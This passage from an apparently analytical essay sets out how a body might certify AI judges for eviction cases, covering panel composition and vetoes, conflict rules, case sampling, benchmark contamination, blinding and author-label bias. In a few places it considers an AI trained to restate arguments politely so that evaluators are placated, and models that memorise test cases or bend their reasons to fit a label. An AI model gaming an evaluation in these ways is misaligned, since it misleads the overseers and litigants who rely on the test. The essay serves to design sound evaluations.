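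*Does Procedural Fairness Impact Public Perception of Judicial Opinions?* (Robinson and Evans, 2025) came closer to a certification test because its participants read excerpts from opinions. In the first of two survey experiments, 861 Americans watched a dashcam video of a police chase that ended when an officer ran the driver off the road. They then read a mock news story about the driver's lawsuit, with an excerpt from the court's opinion. The second experiment, with 1,785 participants, used a video of an anti-abortion protest outside a clinic.

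The researchers randomly varied which side won and how the court explained its decision. In the even-handed version, the court called the case difficult, said the loser had made a good point and the winner had exaggerated, and mentioned long deliberation. In the one-sided version, it called the answer obvious and dismissed the loser's account as wrong.

In the police case, participants who liked the result rated the decision about 20% fairer than those who didn't, while even-handed reasoning added about 5%. In the clinic case, agreement with the result had ten times the effect of the reasoning. The style of reasoning had no detectable effect on support for the courts as an institution.

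The participants also missed much of what they had read. They answered correctly about two-thirds of the time when asked whether the court had found the case difficult, credited the loser's arguments or noticed the winner's exaggerations. Guessing would presumably have got about half right. The participants came from an online survey panel, and evaluators with more time and a sense of duty should do better. Still, a certifying body should test whether its lay evaluators have understood an opinion before it relies on their preferences.

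These results seem to conflict with decades of research on procedural justice, the idea that people judge a decision partly by how the decision-maker treated them. In that research, people who have had a chance to speak tend to regard a process as fairer, even if what they said had little influence on the result. They also accept a decision more readily when they get specific reasons for it, and the people who ask for reasons are usually those who lost. But much of this work concerns people dealing with police officers and judges in person. Robinson and Evans found that the same effects appear on paper, but only weakly.

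The first John Smith experiment may contain another example of readers grading a decision by its result. Participants rated the fairness of a human arbitrator who refused John his refund at about 3.6 on average, and that of an algorithm that imposed the maximum sentence for manslaughter at about 4.4, as calculated from the published estimates. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration. Participants may also have thought that John deserved his refund and that a bank robber whose victim died deserved his sentence.

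None of these participants had anything at stake. A tenant who has just lost her home has far more reason than they did to call the decision unfair, and a tenant who has kept hers may forgive a sloppy opinion.

### Using litigants without asking whether they won

A simple average of litigants' ratings could favour an AI that wrote no better than the human judges. Suppose tenants rate any opinion 6 out of 7 if they win and 3 if they lose, whatever its quality. If the human judges find for tenants in 30% of cases and the AI in 50%, the humans will average 3.9 and the AI 4.5. If the certifying body surveyed only landlords, who rated opinions the same way, the human judges would score higher.

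Comparing losers only with other losers removes this effect, because both groups in the example would give a 3. The comparison requires an AI that already decides real disputes, perhaps in arbitration where both parties have agreed to it. An AI that finds for more tenants will also leave a different set of losers, probably with weaker cases, who may find defeat easier or harder to accept, so the certifying body would need to compare people who lost cases of similar strength.

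If the test uses cases that human judges have already decided, the parties will have read one of the two opinions. A tenant will recognise the opinion ordering her eviction and know that a human judge wrote it. She therefore shouldn't choose between the opinions in her own case, but she can still say what she argued.

The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator already asks parties for something similar. In *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, the association's podcast about the system's launch in November 2025, Bridget McCormack explains that the AI summarises each party's claims, evidence and legal arguments, then asks "Did I get it right?" The parties answer before there is a result they might resent, and the human arbitrator can see their corrections. McCormack says judges have too many cases to offer this. She is describing her own organisation's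 product, which at launch handled only construction disputes decided on documents, but a certifying body could copy the step without using the system.

It would send each party in a test case a short list of the arguments in their court papers and ask them to correct it. The list should stay within those papers, because someone who has known for a year why she lost may remember making a better argument than she did. Evaluators would then check both opinions against the list, asking whether each opinion:

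- mentions the loser's main arguments;
- states them correctly;
- gives a reason for rejecting each one.

Losing litigants could answer these questions in a pilot scheme where the AI decides live cases. The certifying body should ask them only these questions, because the answers can be checked against the text, and should not ask whether they were satisfied.

Former parties to similar disputes could check the opinions in the certification test. A tenant who went through an eviction case two years ago knows which details matter to tenants, but hasn't read either opinion and gains nothing from the result. She may still sympathise with tenants, so the panel needs as many former landlords as former tenants. If the two opinions reach the same result, sympathy for one side gives her no reason to favour either opinion.

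A vendor could train its AI to restate every argument politely and add a sentence in reply. Chen and colleagues similarly worry that explanations might placate people without being true. Former parties can confirm that the opinion contains a reply, but someone with legal training has to decide whether the reply is any good.

### Which group answers which question, and who can veto

The judges, lawyers and academics on the panel should read both opinions and say which result they believe is correct, which is the central question of the persuasion test. They should also mark any misstatement of law. Former parties should check how each opinion treats the loser's arguments.

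Lay evaluators should show whether an ordinary reader can understand the opinion. A short comprehension test would be better than asking them to rate its clarity, because readers may call an opinion clear when they like the result. After they read an eviction opinion, for example, the certifying body could ask them who won, what the main reason was, and what the tenant has to do by what date. These questions have right answers. If readers of the AI's opinions get the date wrong more often than readers of the human opinions, the AI has a defect, even if its readers liked the prose.

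Counting everyone's votes together would be a mistake. On a panel of fifteen with seven legally trained members, the other eight could certify an AI even if all seven believed it got the law wrong.

Letting each group veto the certificate would prevent that but would also block more good systems. Suppose an AI judge deserves certification and each of three groups would pass it 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would pass it only 73% of the time. Each veto therefore has to prevent enough harm to justify blocking those good systems.

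The legal group should have a veto, because nobody else on the panel can catch an error of law and clear writing doesn't make up for one. Failure on the other two questions should delay the certificate. If readers can't find the deadline in an order, the vendor can fix that and have fresh readers try again. If the AI's opinions omit the losing side's main arguments more often than human opinions do, the legal group should reread those cases knowing what is missing, and vote again.

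One objection is that this veto gives the final say to lawyers, who have an interest in who gets to judge. Blinding limits how far evaluators can act on that interest, and the certifying body can publish each group's results separately so that outsiders can see whether the lawyers rejected an AI that did well with everyone else. The veto also covers only this certificate, so if the public objects to having AI judges at all, its representatives can still refuse to use a certified one.

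### An example of a panel of fifteen

Suppose a county wants to certify an AI judge for eviction cases in which the parties agree on the facts. Fifteen is a convenient size for an example, and the number a reliable result requires is a separate statistical question. The panel might look like this:

| Group | Seats | Eligible pool | Task | If the AI does worse than the human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
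| Retired judges, and serving judges from other counties | 4 | 40 | Choose the correct result and mark errors of law | The AI fails, on the combined vote of the seven legal seats |
| Lawyers, one for tenants and one for landlords | 2 | 20 | Same as the judges | Same as the judges |
| Law professor | 1 | 10 | Same as the judges | Same as the judges |
| Former parties, two tenants and two landlords | 4 | 40 | Check whether the opinion states and answers the loser's arguments | The legal group rereads the cases and votes again |
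| People from the jury roll | 4 | 40 | Answer comprehension questions | The vendor revises the AI and new readers test it |

The certifying body would first build a pool of 150 eligible people, ten for each seat. The pool needs to be large because a vendor could guess who might sit on a panel drawn from a dozen well-known retired judges. It could then hire them as consultants years in advance, or train its AI on their published opinions.

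Next come the conflict exclusions. Everyone in the pool would disclose their income, clients and pending cases for the past three years, and update the disclosure before each test. The body would exclude:

- anyone who has taken money from the vendor or one of its competitors;
- retired judges who earn fees from deciding disputes that the AI could take over;
- judges who might hear appeals from it;
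- lawyers and parties with open cases in the county's housing court;
- anyone who took part in one of the test cases.

Opinions about AI are harder to handle. Excluding everyone who has expressed one would remove most people who have thought about the subject, so the body might exclude only those who have campaigned for or against AI judges. If the exclusions leave a group with fewer than about five people per seat, the body should recruit more before the draw.

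The body would then draw names at random within each group, in public, after the vendor has handed over the final version of its AI. Drawing within groups prevents a panel with two landlords' lawyers and none for tenants. Random selection also makes the panel harder to influence. If a vendor had secretly won over ten of the seventy people in the legal pools, they would get a majority of the seven legal seats less than 1% of the time. But a random draw can't correct a bias that the whole pool shares. If every retired judge in the state dislikes the idea of an AI judge, the four on the panel will too.

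Each side could then challenge some of the names. The vendor is one side, but the other is less obvious than it would be in a trial. The body could appoint a joint committee of tenants' and landlords' organisations to fill that role, like the consumer and business groups that Volokh imagined jointly approving an AI arbitrator. Either side could object to any evaluator for a stated reason, such as an undisclosed client, and the body would rule on the objection.

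Each side could also remove two people without giving a reason, at most one of them from the legal seats. The next random name from the same group would replace each person removed. At least eleven of the original fifteen would therefore remain after these challenges. If each side had ten such challenges, the vendor could remove the known sceptics and the committee the known enthusiasts, leaving only people whose views are unknown.

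Challenges make evaluators harder to protect, because nobody can challenge an evaluator without learning something about them. The body could circulate profiles without names, listing each person's career, past clients and publication subjects. That would hide a former tenant's identity, but housing lawyers in a small county would recognise one another. If the body expects serious pressure on evaluators, it might drop the unexplained challenges and rely on the exclusions and the draw.

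Finally, members of the pool would serve a fixed term, say three years, with a third leaving each year and no immediate reappointment. An evaluator whose term ends on a known date has less reason to please whoever controls renewals, although payment and later jobs can still create pressure. The body would draw a new panel for each test, and nobody would evaluate the same vendor's AI twice, so a vendor couldn't study one panel's preferences and tailor the next version to them. But an AI might then pass before one panel and fail before the next without having changed. The body could measure how far the two panels' standards differ by having each new panel grade a few pairs of opinions from the previous test, mixed in with the new ones.

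## Selecting the test cases and the human opinions to compare

Suppose evaluators prefer an AI's opinion to the human one in 70% of routine rent cases, but in only 30% of cases where the tenant says the landlord neglected repairs. In a test with 80 rent cases and 20 repair cases, the AI would win 62% of the comparisons. With 20 rent cases and 80 repair cases, it would win 38%. Whoever picks the cases can therefore determine the result, even if the evaluators are honest and the blinding is perfect.

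### A random draw or a weighted one

The simplest protection is to draw cases at random from the court's list. The win rate then estimates how the AI would do on that court's real work. A random draw also produces a fair mix of human judges, because a judge who decides a fifth of the cases will supply about a fifth of the human opinions used for comparison.

However, a random draw includes few rare cases. If 2% of a court's eviction cases involve a disabled tenant's right to special arrangements, a draw of 100 cases has a 13% chance of containing none of them and will usually contain only one to three, so an AI that handled every such case badly would lose few points.

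The certifying body can instead divide the docket into types of case, or strata, and draw at random within each, taking extra cases of the rare types. To estimate the overall win rate, it then weights each type by how common it is:

W = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + sₖwₖ

Here s is a case type's share of the docket and w is the AI's win rate on that type. Without the weights, the extra cases of rare types would count for too much. The body should also publish the win rate for each type, since a good average can hide a bad result on one of them.

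Sorting the cases by whether they are "hard" is risky, because a person who has read the file and knows the result can apply that label selectively. A clerk can more safely sort them by features visible on the court papers, such as whether the tenant raised a legal defence or which statute the claim relies on.

Only ordinary case files can support a certificate for ordinary cases. A housing court's files have handwritten answers, missing pages and photographs of mould, and an AI judge there would have to work from them. These files cost more to copy and anonymise than published appeals, which are tempting as test cases because they are easy to obtain and come with polished human opinions.

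A single test should also cover only one area of law. Spreading 120 cases over twelve areas leaves ten for each, too few to tell a weak AI from a good one.

### Why decided cases are not typical disputes

In 1984, George Priest and Benjamin Klein published a model of why some disputes reach judgment while most settle. Suppose a landlord claims $6,000 in rent and each side would spend $1,000 on a trial. The landlord thinks he has a 60% chance of winning, so he expects a trial to bring him $3,600 minus $1,000, or $2,600. The tenant thinks the landlord has a 50% chance, so she expects a trial to cost her $3,000 plus $1,000, or $4,000. Both would prefer any settlement between $2,600 and $4,000 to a trial.

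They will have no such deal available only if the landlord is much more optimistic about his case than the tenant is. If p is each side's estimate of the landlord's chance, C each side's costs and J the amount at stake, the condition is:

p(landlord) − p(tenant) > (C(landlord) + C(tenant)) / J

In this example the gap must exceed one-third. Gaps that wide are more likely in close cases, because in clear cases both sides can see who will win. The disputes that reach judgment therefore tend to be close. In the simplest version of the model, where both sides have the same amount at stake and estimate their chances fairly accurately, plaintiffs win about half of the judged cases, even if the law favours one side in most disputes. The win rate in eviction courts can be very different, because the landlord wins by default when a tenant never responds.

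This selection does no harm if the AI judge would receive cases selected in the same way. It distorts the test if the certifying body samples cases from a later stage than the one where the AI would work. Appeals come only from losers who can afford them and think they might win, and courts publish only some of their rulings. Even a list of judgments leaves out disputes that the parties settled while waiting for the judge's decision. The body should therefore sample from all cases that were ready for a judge to decide.

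An AI judge could also change which cases reach it. If lawyers could predict its rulings more accurately, more of the clear cases would settle, and the remaining cases would be more evenly balanced than the ones it was tested on.

### Cases the AI has already read

An AI trained on a published opinion may reproduce the court's result and reasoning without working anything out. Researchers call this contamination. To avoid it, the certifying body needs held-out cases, which the vendor has never seen and the AI's training data didn't include.

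Legal benchmarks, the standard question sets used to compare models, show how common the problem is. Each question in one benchmark, CaseHOLD, gives a passage from a US opinion that cites an earlier case, and the model chooses which of five statements describes what the earlier case decided. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports a test of ten models on 406 of these questions. When the models saw only the citation, they chose correctly between 35% and 74% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A case name can hint at the subject, so this may not all be memory, but the best models clearly recognised many of the cases.

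The models didn't depend on that knowledge, though. Their scores fell by less than six percentage points when they were given the full passage with invented case names and citations, a technique from *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025). This is only mildly reassuring for a certification test, because those passages contain clues to the answer, while an AI judge that remembered who won a lawsuit would avoid the hardest part of its task.

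Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, tested models for contamination on a set of US tax problems. They showed each model several near-identical wordings of a problem and asked it to pick the original. After correcting for guessing, they estimated contamination at 25% to 29% for GPT-4o and above 90% for Gemini 3 Pro, a much newer model. On yes-or-no questions about amounts of tax, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 99% to 86% when they altered the figures in the cases, and to 75% when they also altered the figures in the statutes. GPT-4o stayed at 80%. The false amounts in the altered problems were within about 5% of the true ones, which may have made those problems harder, so memory might not explain the whole drop.

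Changing only the wording of the questions had little effect on scores. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92% on a set of questions that needed no arithmetic and 89% on paraphrased versions. A certifying body therefore learns little about whether the AI remembers a published case by rewording it. Changing the facts works better, but it may change which side should win. If it does, the existing human opinion no longer fits the case, and someone has to write a new one.

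Unpublished files avoid that expense, but an AI judge may still have been trained on them. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even restricted test sets can enter training data indirectly, for example when developers train one model on another's output. A lawyer may have pasted the court papers into a chatbot. A court that builds its own AI judge may have trained it on its own old files.

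The remaining option is to use cases that arose after the AI's training ended. The body has to take the vendor's word for that date or inspect the training records, and it must cut off the AI's internet access during the test. Collecting enough cases of a rare type may take a year or more. Researchers also have trouble limiting their tests to such cases. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of the European Court of Human Rights, found in early experiments that models had memorised cases, especially famous ones, and it tested a model whose training ran to August 2025, later than some of the test cases.

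That study also took the facts it gave the model from the court's judgments. A judge usually knows the result when writing up the facts and may describe them in a way that supports it. An AI being certified should instead get the papers the parties filed.

The certifying body can also run its own simple check by giving the AI only the parties' names and the case number and asking who won. If landlords win 80% of the court's cases, an AI that always guesses "landlord" will be right 80% of the time, so only a clearly higher score would suggest that it remembers the cases.

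### Cases that opposing groups accept

Volokh suggests another way to stop one side from choosing convenient cases. A consumer group and a business group would agree on a set of test disputes for an AI arbitrator, and on the correct result or range of results for each. Both groups would approve the AI if its results matched those they had agreed on, or were acceptable to both groups on balance.

Suppose a customer paid $1,000 for a repair that fixed only half the fault. The consumer group would accept a refund of $450 to $800, and the business group would accept $250 to $550. The agreed range is the overlap, $450 to $550. Each group should write down its range before it sees the AI's decision, or it will be tempted to adjust the range to fit that decision.

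Sometimes the ranges won't overlap. Dropping those disputes would leave only the uncontroversial ones, and almost any system could pass. Volokh argues that the AI need only be about as good as the human alternative. The certifying body could test this by having several human judges decide each disputed case, then asking both groups to rate all the results without knowing which is the AI's. The AI passes if each group finds its results at least as acceptable as the judges', even though the groups still disagree about the right answer.

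An agreement between the groups can hide weaknesses in the method. The groups might trade, each accepting a bad range in one case to get a good one in another. They might also set ranges so wide that they exclude nothing. A tenant without a lawyer may not belong to any organisation. Cases that the groups nominate are therefore useful when added to a random draw, but they are a poor replacement for it.

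### Cases with a known truth

Volokh's separate test of fact-finding needs cases in which the organisers know what really happened. Some of the witnesses would be lying, some mistaken and some truthful, and the set would include easy and difficult cases. The organisers could use cases in which decisive evidence emerged later, and they could also leave such evidence out of the file that the AI and the human judges receive.

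The test set needs to be balanced, because an AI that always disbelieved the prosecution would get a perfect score if the organisers used only convictions that DNA evidence later overturned. Famous exonerations also have the contamination problem. Withholding evidence from obscure case files is safer, provided that the evidence is decisive.

Volokh concedes that cases in which the truth comes out aren't typical, since in many disputes it never does. He asks why, if the AI did as well as human judges on those cases, anyone should trust it less than them on the uncertain ones. One reason is that the AI may have learned to detect signs that are common in provable lies but absent elsewhere. A lie that a bank record exposes may look nothing like a landlord's honest but mistaken memory of a phone call. A good score would still be better evidence of fact-finding ability than any number of persuasive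 opinions.

### Rulings by higher courts as anchors

In *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, the law professor Michael Hasday (2025) wants to measure legal accuracy directly and objects that an opinion can be persuasive but wrong. In his example, a reader believes that a father with a baby stroller did not break a ban on vehicles in the park. A long opinion against the father almost changes the reader's mind, while a one-line opinion in his favour has no effect. The example doesn't damage Volokh's test, because Volokh counts a reader as persuaded by whichever opinion they end up agreeing with, so the one-line opinion would win. Hasday's other objection is harder to answer. People often disagree about who the experts are, so a panel's verdict may not convince people who distrust the panel.

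Hasday proposes to rely on the court hierarchy instead. A court would assign cases at random to AI and human judges of the same rank and compare how often human judges on a higher court agreed with each group. It could also compare how often the losing parties appealed. The method suits decisions based on written documents, since an appeal court can't see a witness's facial expressions as the trial judge could. Hasday would exclude cases in which the higher court overruled one of its own precedents, because the lower judge was bound to follow it.

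Hasday recognises that appealed cases are unusual. The US Supreme Court reviews only about 0.1% of federal appeals court decisions. He would therefore have higher courts, or a new tier of judges, review a random selection of decisions. His example is the US Board of Immigration Appeals, whose 23 members usually decide cases alone and on paper. The attorney general could promote some of them to a new reviewing court and give their old seats to AI judges. The new court would then review random decisions by both the AI judges and the remaining human members.

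This would be a fair comparison, but it requires an AI that already decides real cases, which is what a certificate is supposed to permit. A ruling upheld on appeal also doesn't always show that the higher court agrees with it, because where a trial judge has discretion, a higher court often upholds a decision that it wouldn't have made itself.

A certifying body can still use past appeals by giving the AI the papers that the trial judge had and checking whether its result matches the appeal ruling. The sample must contain upheld and reversed decisions in their usual proportions. If it contained only reversals, the human trial judges would score zero because all their decisions had been reversed, and any AI would look good by comparison.

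The body can also use appeals to test the evaluators. It would take cases in which a higher court unanimously settled a clear point of law, and pair a human opinion that got the point right with one that got it wrong. It would then mix these pairs in with the others. Whatever its view of the AI, a panel that often chose the wrong opinion would have shown that it can't recognise a legal error.

But a handful of pairs can't show which individual evaluators are weak. If the body dismissed anyone who got fewer than five out of six right, it would lose 22% of evaluators who are right 85% of the time and keep 11% of those who guess. The body should instead use the combined score to judge the whole panel.

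### Who writes the comparator opinions

Existing opinions are especially useful for comparison because judges wrote them under ordinary pressure and with real consequences, but many decisions have no opinion. Volokh notes that human judges often issue one-line rulings, while the public would probably expect an AI judge to give a fuller explanation. Comparing three pages from the AI with one line from a judge will teach an evaluator little about whose judgment is better, and the difference in length may reveal which one the AI wrote. Excluding every case without an opinion would remove much of the ordinary docket.

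The certifying body can fill the gap by commissioning opinions. It would pick judges from the same court at random, give them the case papers without the original ruling, and ask them to decide the case and write reasons. None of these judges should also sit on the panel.

Human judges in the test should work under their normal conditions. If they usually spend about 25 minutes on a file, giving them a whole day would hold the AI to a standard that litigants don't get from human judges, and giving them five minutes would make the AI look better than it is. A judge who usually has a law clerk and standard paragraphs should have them in the test.

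Judges who know they are taking part in a test may try harder than usual, or less hard because their opinions won't affect real parties. To find out, the body could commission new opinions in a few cases that already have one, and ask evaluators to compare the two human versions. If evaluators usually prefer the commissioned opinions, the test is holding the AI to a higher standard than judges meet in their ordinary work.

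### Human opinions that contain AI text

A comparator opinion with a judge's name on it may now be partly the work of AI. The best evidence comes from an experiment in Pakistan. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports that 1,559 trial judges were randomly assigned to three groups. The largest group, of 1,197 judges, was given JudgeGPT and trained to use it. The researchers had built this chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and connected it to about 129,000 Pakistani opinions and statutes. Another 180 judges received the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and 182 received only the general course.

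JudgeGPT appears to have made the courts faster. At the median level of exposure to trained users, a district resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of roughly 6%. Appeals per resolved case didn't rise, but the data covered only the first year after the rollout, which is too soon to know how many decisions higher courts would reverse. In about a fifth of their requests, judges handed over substantive work, such as assessing the right decision or writing an opinion with little guidance.

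An AI-text detector attributed 15% of the text in the control group's opinions to AI, even though those judges had no access to JudgeGPT. More than half of them described themselves as frequent users of generative AI. The detector may have mistaken some formulaic legal prose for AI text, but a court can't keep its opinions free of AI just by not supplying a tool. Access to JudgeGPT with training raised the AI share by an estimated 8.5 percentage points, though this estimate is uncertain because it relies on opinions from only 191 judges.

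AI help may also make the human opinions harder for an AI judge to beat. Another AI model compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after the training, without labels showing which came first. It rated the later opinion better in about 59% of pairs for trained JudgeGPT users and 42% for the control group, although this difference is uncertain too. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample blind agreed with the model on 71% of pairs and with each other on 73%.

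US judges seem to use AI less often. In the December 2025 survey mentioned earlier, most of the federal judges had tried AI at work, but only 22% used it weekly or daily (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*). About 40% said that other people in their chambers used it for legal research, and 24% had no official policy. Only 22% of the sampled judges responded, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to do so. Use may also have grown since the survey.

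Other reports describe how judges use AI but not how many do. The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* summarises 13 interviews with judges from late 2025. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that all of these judges used generative AI, some to summarise long filings or draft written work, but the project had looked for early adopters. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (March 2026) reported that federal judges were exploring AI for jury instructions and procedural histories.

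AI could write a large share of an opinion without affecting the decision if it drafted only sections like the procedural history, which recounts what has happened in the case. The certifying body should therefore ask the judge and the clerks which parts AI drafted, and use a detector only to check their answers.

Whether to accept AI-assisted comparators depends on what the court wants to know. Litigants who would otherwise get a judge who uses an AI tool have an interest in how the AI judge compares with that judge. But a court learns little about human judgment from comparing two pieces of AI writing, and such comparisons pull the win rate towards 50%. If an AI judge wins 40% of comparisons with unaided judges, but a similar AI wrote 30% of the comparator opinions, its expected win rate rises to 43%.

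Old published opinions contain no AI text, but they are probably in the training data of the AI under test. Recent ones may not be in that data, but an AI may have written parts of them. Unpublished files from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 largely avoid both problems. Their main drawback is that the law may have changed since then, so the AI and the evaluators need the statutes as they stood at the time.

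### A sampling plan for one county

The county that assembled the panel of fifteen also needs cases for it to read. Its certificate would cover only evictions with agreed facts, so the test needs no fact-finding cases. A plan with 120 main cases could look like this:

| Type of case | Share of docket | Expected in a random draw of 120 | Cases in the plan | From older files | From recent files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
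| Unpaid rent, no legal defence | 60% | 72 | 42 | 28 | 14 |
| Unpaid rent, with a defence such as disrepair or faulty notice | 20% | 24 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Breach of another term of the lease | 12% | 14 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Subsidised housing | 6% | 7 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Rare protections, such as those for disabled tenants | 2% | 2 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 100% | about 120 | 120 | 80 | 40 |

The older files are unpublished and date from 2018 to 2021. The AI's opinion in each is compared with the original opinion if the judge gave reasons, and otherwise with a commissioned opinion that a judge writes without AI. The recent files date from after the AI's training ended, and its opinions in them are compared with those of the court's judges, who use whatever AI help they normally use. The body reports a win rate for each set. If the AI beat unaided judges but lost to judges with an AI tool, the county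 would do better to keep its judges and buy the tool. With only 40 recent cases, the win rate for the recent set could easily be off by 15 percentage points.

The body adds 30 pairs that don't count towards the win rate:

- 12 cases that tenants' and landlords' organisations nominate, six from each side;
- 12 cases that went to appeal, with reversals in their usual proportion;
- 6 pairs of human opinions that check whether the evaluators can spot a legal error.

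An evaluator who spent half an hour on each of the 150 pairs would need 75 hours, or about two working weeks. Paired cases that differ only in a party's race or sex belong to the adversarial review.

The body draws the cases after the vendor has handed over the final version of its AI. It publishes the number of cases of each type in advance but keeps the chosen cases secret, even after the test if it may reuse some of them. If a case's file is incomplete, the body replaces the case with the next random one of the same type and records the reason. Without that rule, a clerk could remove awkward cases by calling their files incomplete.

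Suppose the AI then wins 24 of the 42 simple rent cases, 15 of the 30 with a defence, 9 of the 18 about other lease terms, 7 of the 15 on subsidised housing and 3 of the 15 on rare protections. That is 58 of 120 comparisons, or 48%. Its win rate is 53% when each type is weighted by its share of the docket. The weighted figure better estimates how the AI would do across the county's cases, but it doesn't show that the AI lost 12 of the 15 cases about disabled tenants and others with special protection. The body could limit the certificate to the other four types and leave those cases to human judges.

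## What evaluators are shown and what is hidden from them

The certifying body has to decide how much of each court file the evaluators read. Suppose a tenant withholds rent because her boiler is broken, and the opinion evicting her says that she never told the landlord. Her file contains a text message to him with a photograph of the boiler. An evaluator who reads only the opinion will probably find it sound, while one who has read the file will know that it rests on a mistake. The certifying body also has to decide what the evaluators must not learn, above all which opinion the AI wrote.

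### How much of the file to read

Reading two opinions on the same case helps a little, because one may mention a fact that the other leaves out. But if only one opinion mentions the text message, an evaluator without the file can't tell whether its author invented the message or the other author overlooked it.

The parties' court papers, such as the landlord's claim, the tenant's answer and any written arguments, settle many of these doubts in a few pages. They are less useful when a tenant without a lawyer doesn't mention her best evidence, which evaluators would find only in the full file, with the lease, receipts and photographs.

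More reading means fewer cases or more weeks of work. The county's eviction test has 150 pairs of opinions and allows half an hour for each. If the court papers add 15 minutes per case and the full file adds an hour, the choice looks like this:

| What evaluators read | Hours for 150 pairs | Pairs in 75 hours | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two opinions | 75 | 150 | Facts that both opinions omit, and facts that one invents |
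| The opinions and the court papers | 113 | 100 | Evidence that neither party mentioned |
| The opinions and the full file | 225 | 50 | Whatever they overlook in the file |

With one verdict per pair, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 8 percentage points for 150 pairs, 10 for 100 and 14 for 50. Cutting the number of cases to a third would therefore make the estimate much less precise. A sensible compromise is to give the legally trained evaluators the court papers in every case and the full file in a random 20 cases, which adds about 15 hours. If they often change their choice after reading the full file, the court papers weren't enough.

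A short neutral summary of each file would save evaluators time, but its writer could favour one side without meaning to. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025), AI models summarised Swiss court cases from the viewpoint of a judge, a prosecutor or another participant. Three people with Swiss legal training then rated how well each summary covered the key facts and the legal reasoning, and said whether it favoured a particular party. A certifying body could check its own summaries for bias by putting the same questions to outside lawyers before any evaluator sees them.

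### Asking for a view before showing the opinions

Evaluators could also read the court papers and write down who they think should win before reading the two opinions. This would show whether an opinion changed their minds or matched what they already believed.

Suppose the AI and the human judge reached opposite results in 40 cases. Before reading their opinions, an evaluator provisionally agrees with the AI in 24 cases and with the human in 16. After reading them, she switches to the AI's side in three cases and to the human's in two, so she ends up agreeing with the AI in 25. The persuasion test counts all 25, but her provisional views show that the AI's writing had little to do with its score.

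Comparing evaluators' verdicts before and after they read the AI's opinion can also help detect manipulation. If most favour the tenant after reading the papers, but most favour the landlord after reading the AI's opinion, the opinion either pointed out something they had missed or misled them. Someone should review those cases using the full file.

The drawback of asking evaluators to write down a provisional view is that they may then defend it, which would make every opinion look less persuasive than it is. The body can measure this effect by asking for provisional views in a random half of each evaluator's cases and comparing how often evaluators choose the AI's opinion in the two halves. If they change sides much less often than the other half would suggest, writing down a view is affecting the results.

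### What to hide

Volokh asks only that evaluators not know which contestant is the computer. In practice, the certifying body has to hide several other things, some because they could sway evaluators directly and some because they give away the author:

- **The vendor.** An evaluator may admire the company or distrust it, and may know how its products write.
- **The sponsor.** If a landlords' association or the court's own budget office is paying for the test, evaluators may guess which result it wants.
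- **The real outcome.** If the human opinion is the original one and the evaluator knows that the landlord won, an opinion for the tenant must be the AI's. The file should therefore stop before the judgment, with no appeal notice or eviction warrant in it.
- **Other evaluators' grades.** A panel that defers to its most senior judge supplies one opinion several times over. Evaluators should submit their grades before they discuss a case.

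Dates can also reveal who wrote an opinion. If an opinion on a 2019 file cites a 2023 ruling, evaluators will know that the original judge didn't write it. The staff who deal with evaluators shouldn't know who wrote each opinion either, since they could disclose it by accident. One person outside that team can assign code numbers to the opinions and keep the key until the grades are final.

The body can't easily hide that the test involves AI, because the evaluators volunteered for it. But it can tell them that some pairs contain two human opinions, as the six pairs with a known legal error do. Then an evaluator who is sure that a person wrote one opinion can't conclude that an AI wrote the other.

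### What happens when readers see a label

Experiments in other fields suggest that hiding the author's identity makes a large difference. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. The researchers took 30 of the retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people read pairs and chose the passage that better matched the intended style. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw reversed labels.

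People chose the AI's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% when the label said a human wrote it. If the passages were judicial opinions and the pass mark were 50%, the AI would pass a test without labels but fail one with correct labels, even though the texts were the same.

One retelling had to avoid the letter "e". GPT-4 broke the rule nine times, and labelling its version as human-written didn't make people more likely to choose it. Under that false label, 6 of 33 people chose it, compared with 12 of 31 under the correct one. These numbers are small, but they suggest that labels influence readers less when readers can check an answer. An evaluator can check whether an opinion states the right notice period, but a label could matter more when the question is whether a landlord behaved "reasonably".

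Replacing the human evaluators with AI models wouldn't solve the problem. When thirteen models did the same task, reversing the labels changed their choices by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for people. Models also changed their reasons to suit the label. Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented science-fiction vocabulary when the text was labeled as his, and called it excessive when the text was labeled as AI-written. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that the AI systems it tested all gave lower ratings to research papers that declared an AI author, but not to papers that declared AI help with writing, code or research.

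Telling evaluators that AI wrote a document can lower their scores even for legal correctness, which is less a matter of taste than literary style. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024) showed 33 lawyers and 42 law students in Czechia two one-page acknowledgements of debt. People had written both documents, but each participant saw one labelled "AI-generated" and the other labelled "human-crafted". The average score for legal correctness was 4.69 out of 5 under the human label and 4.21 under the AI label. Thirty-five participants scored the document labelled human-crafted higher, and only seven scored the one labelled AI-generated higher.

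The lawyers seemed less affected than the students, with a gap of 0.31 points compared with 0.62, but this difference could be due to chance. The participants saw two prominently labelled documents side by side, which may have made them think harder about AI than they would at work. Still, a false label changed their answers even when the question was whether a short form met the requirements of the Czech Civil Code.

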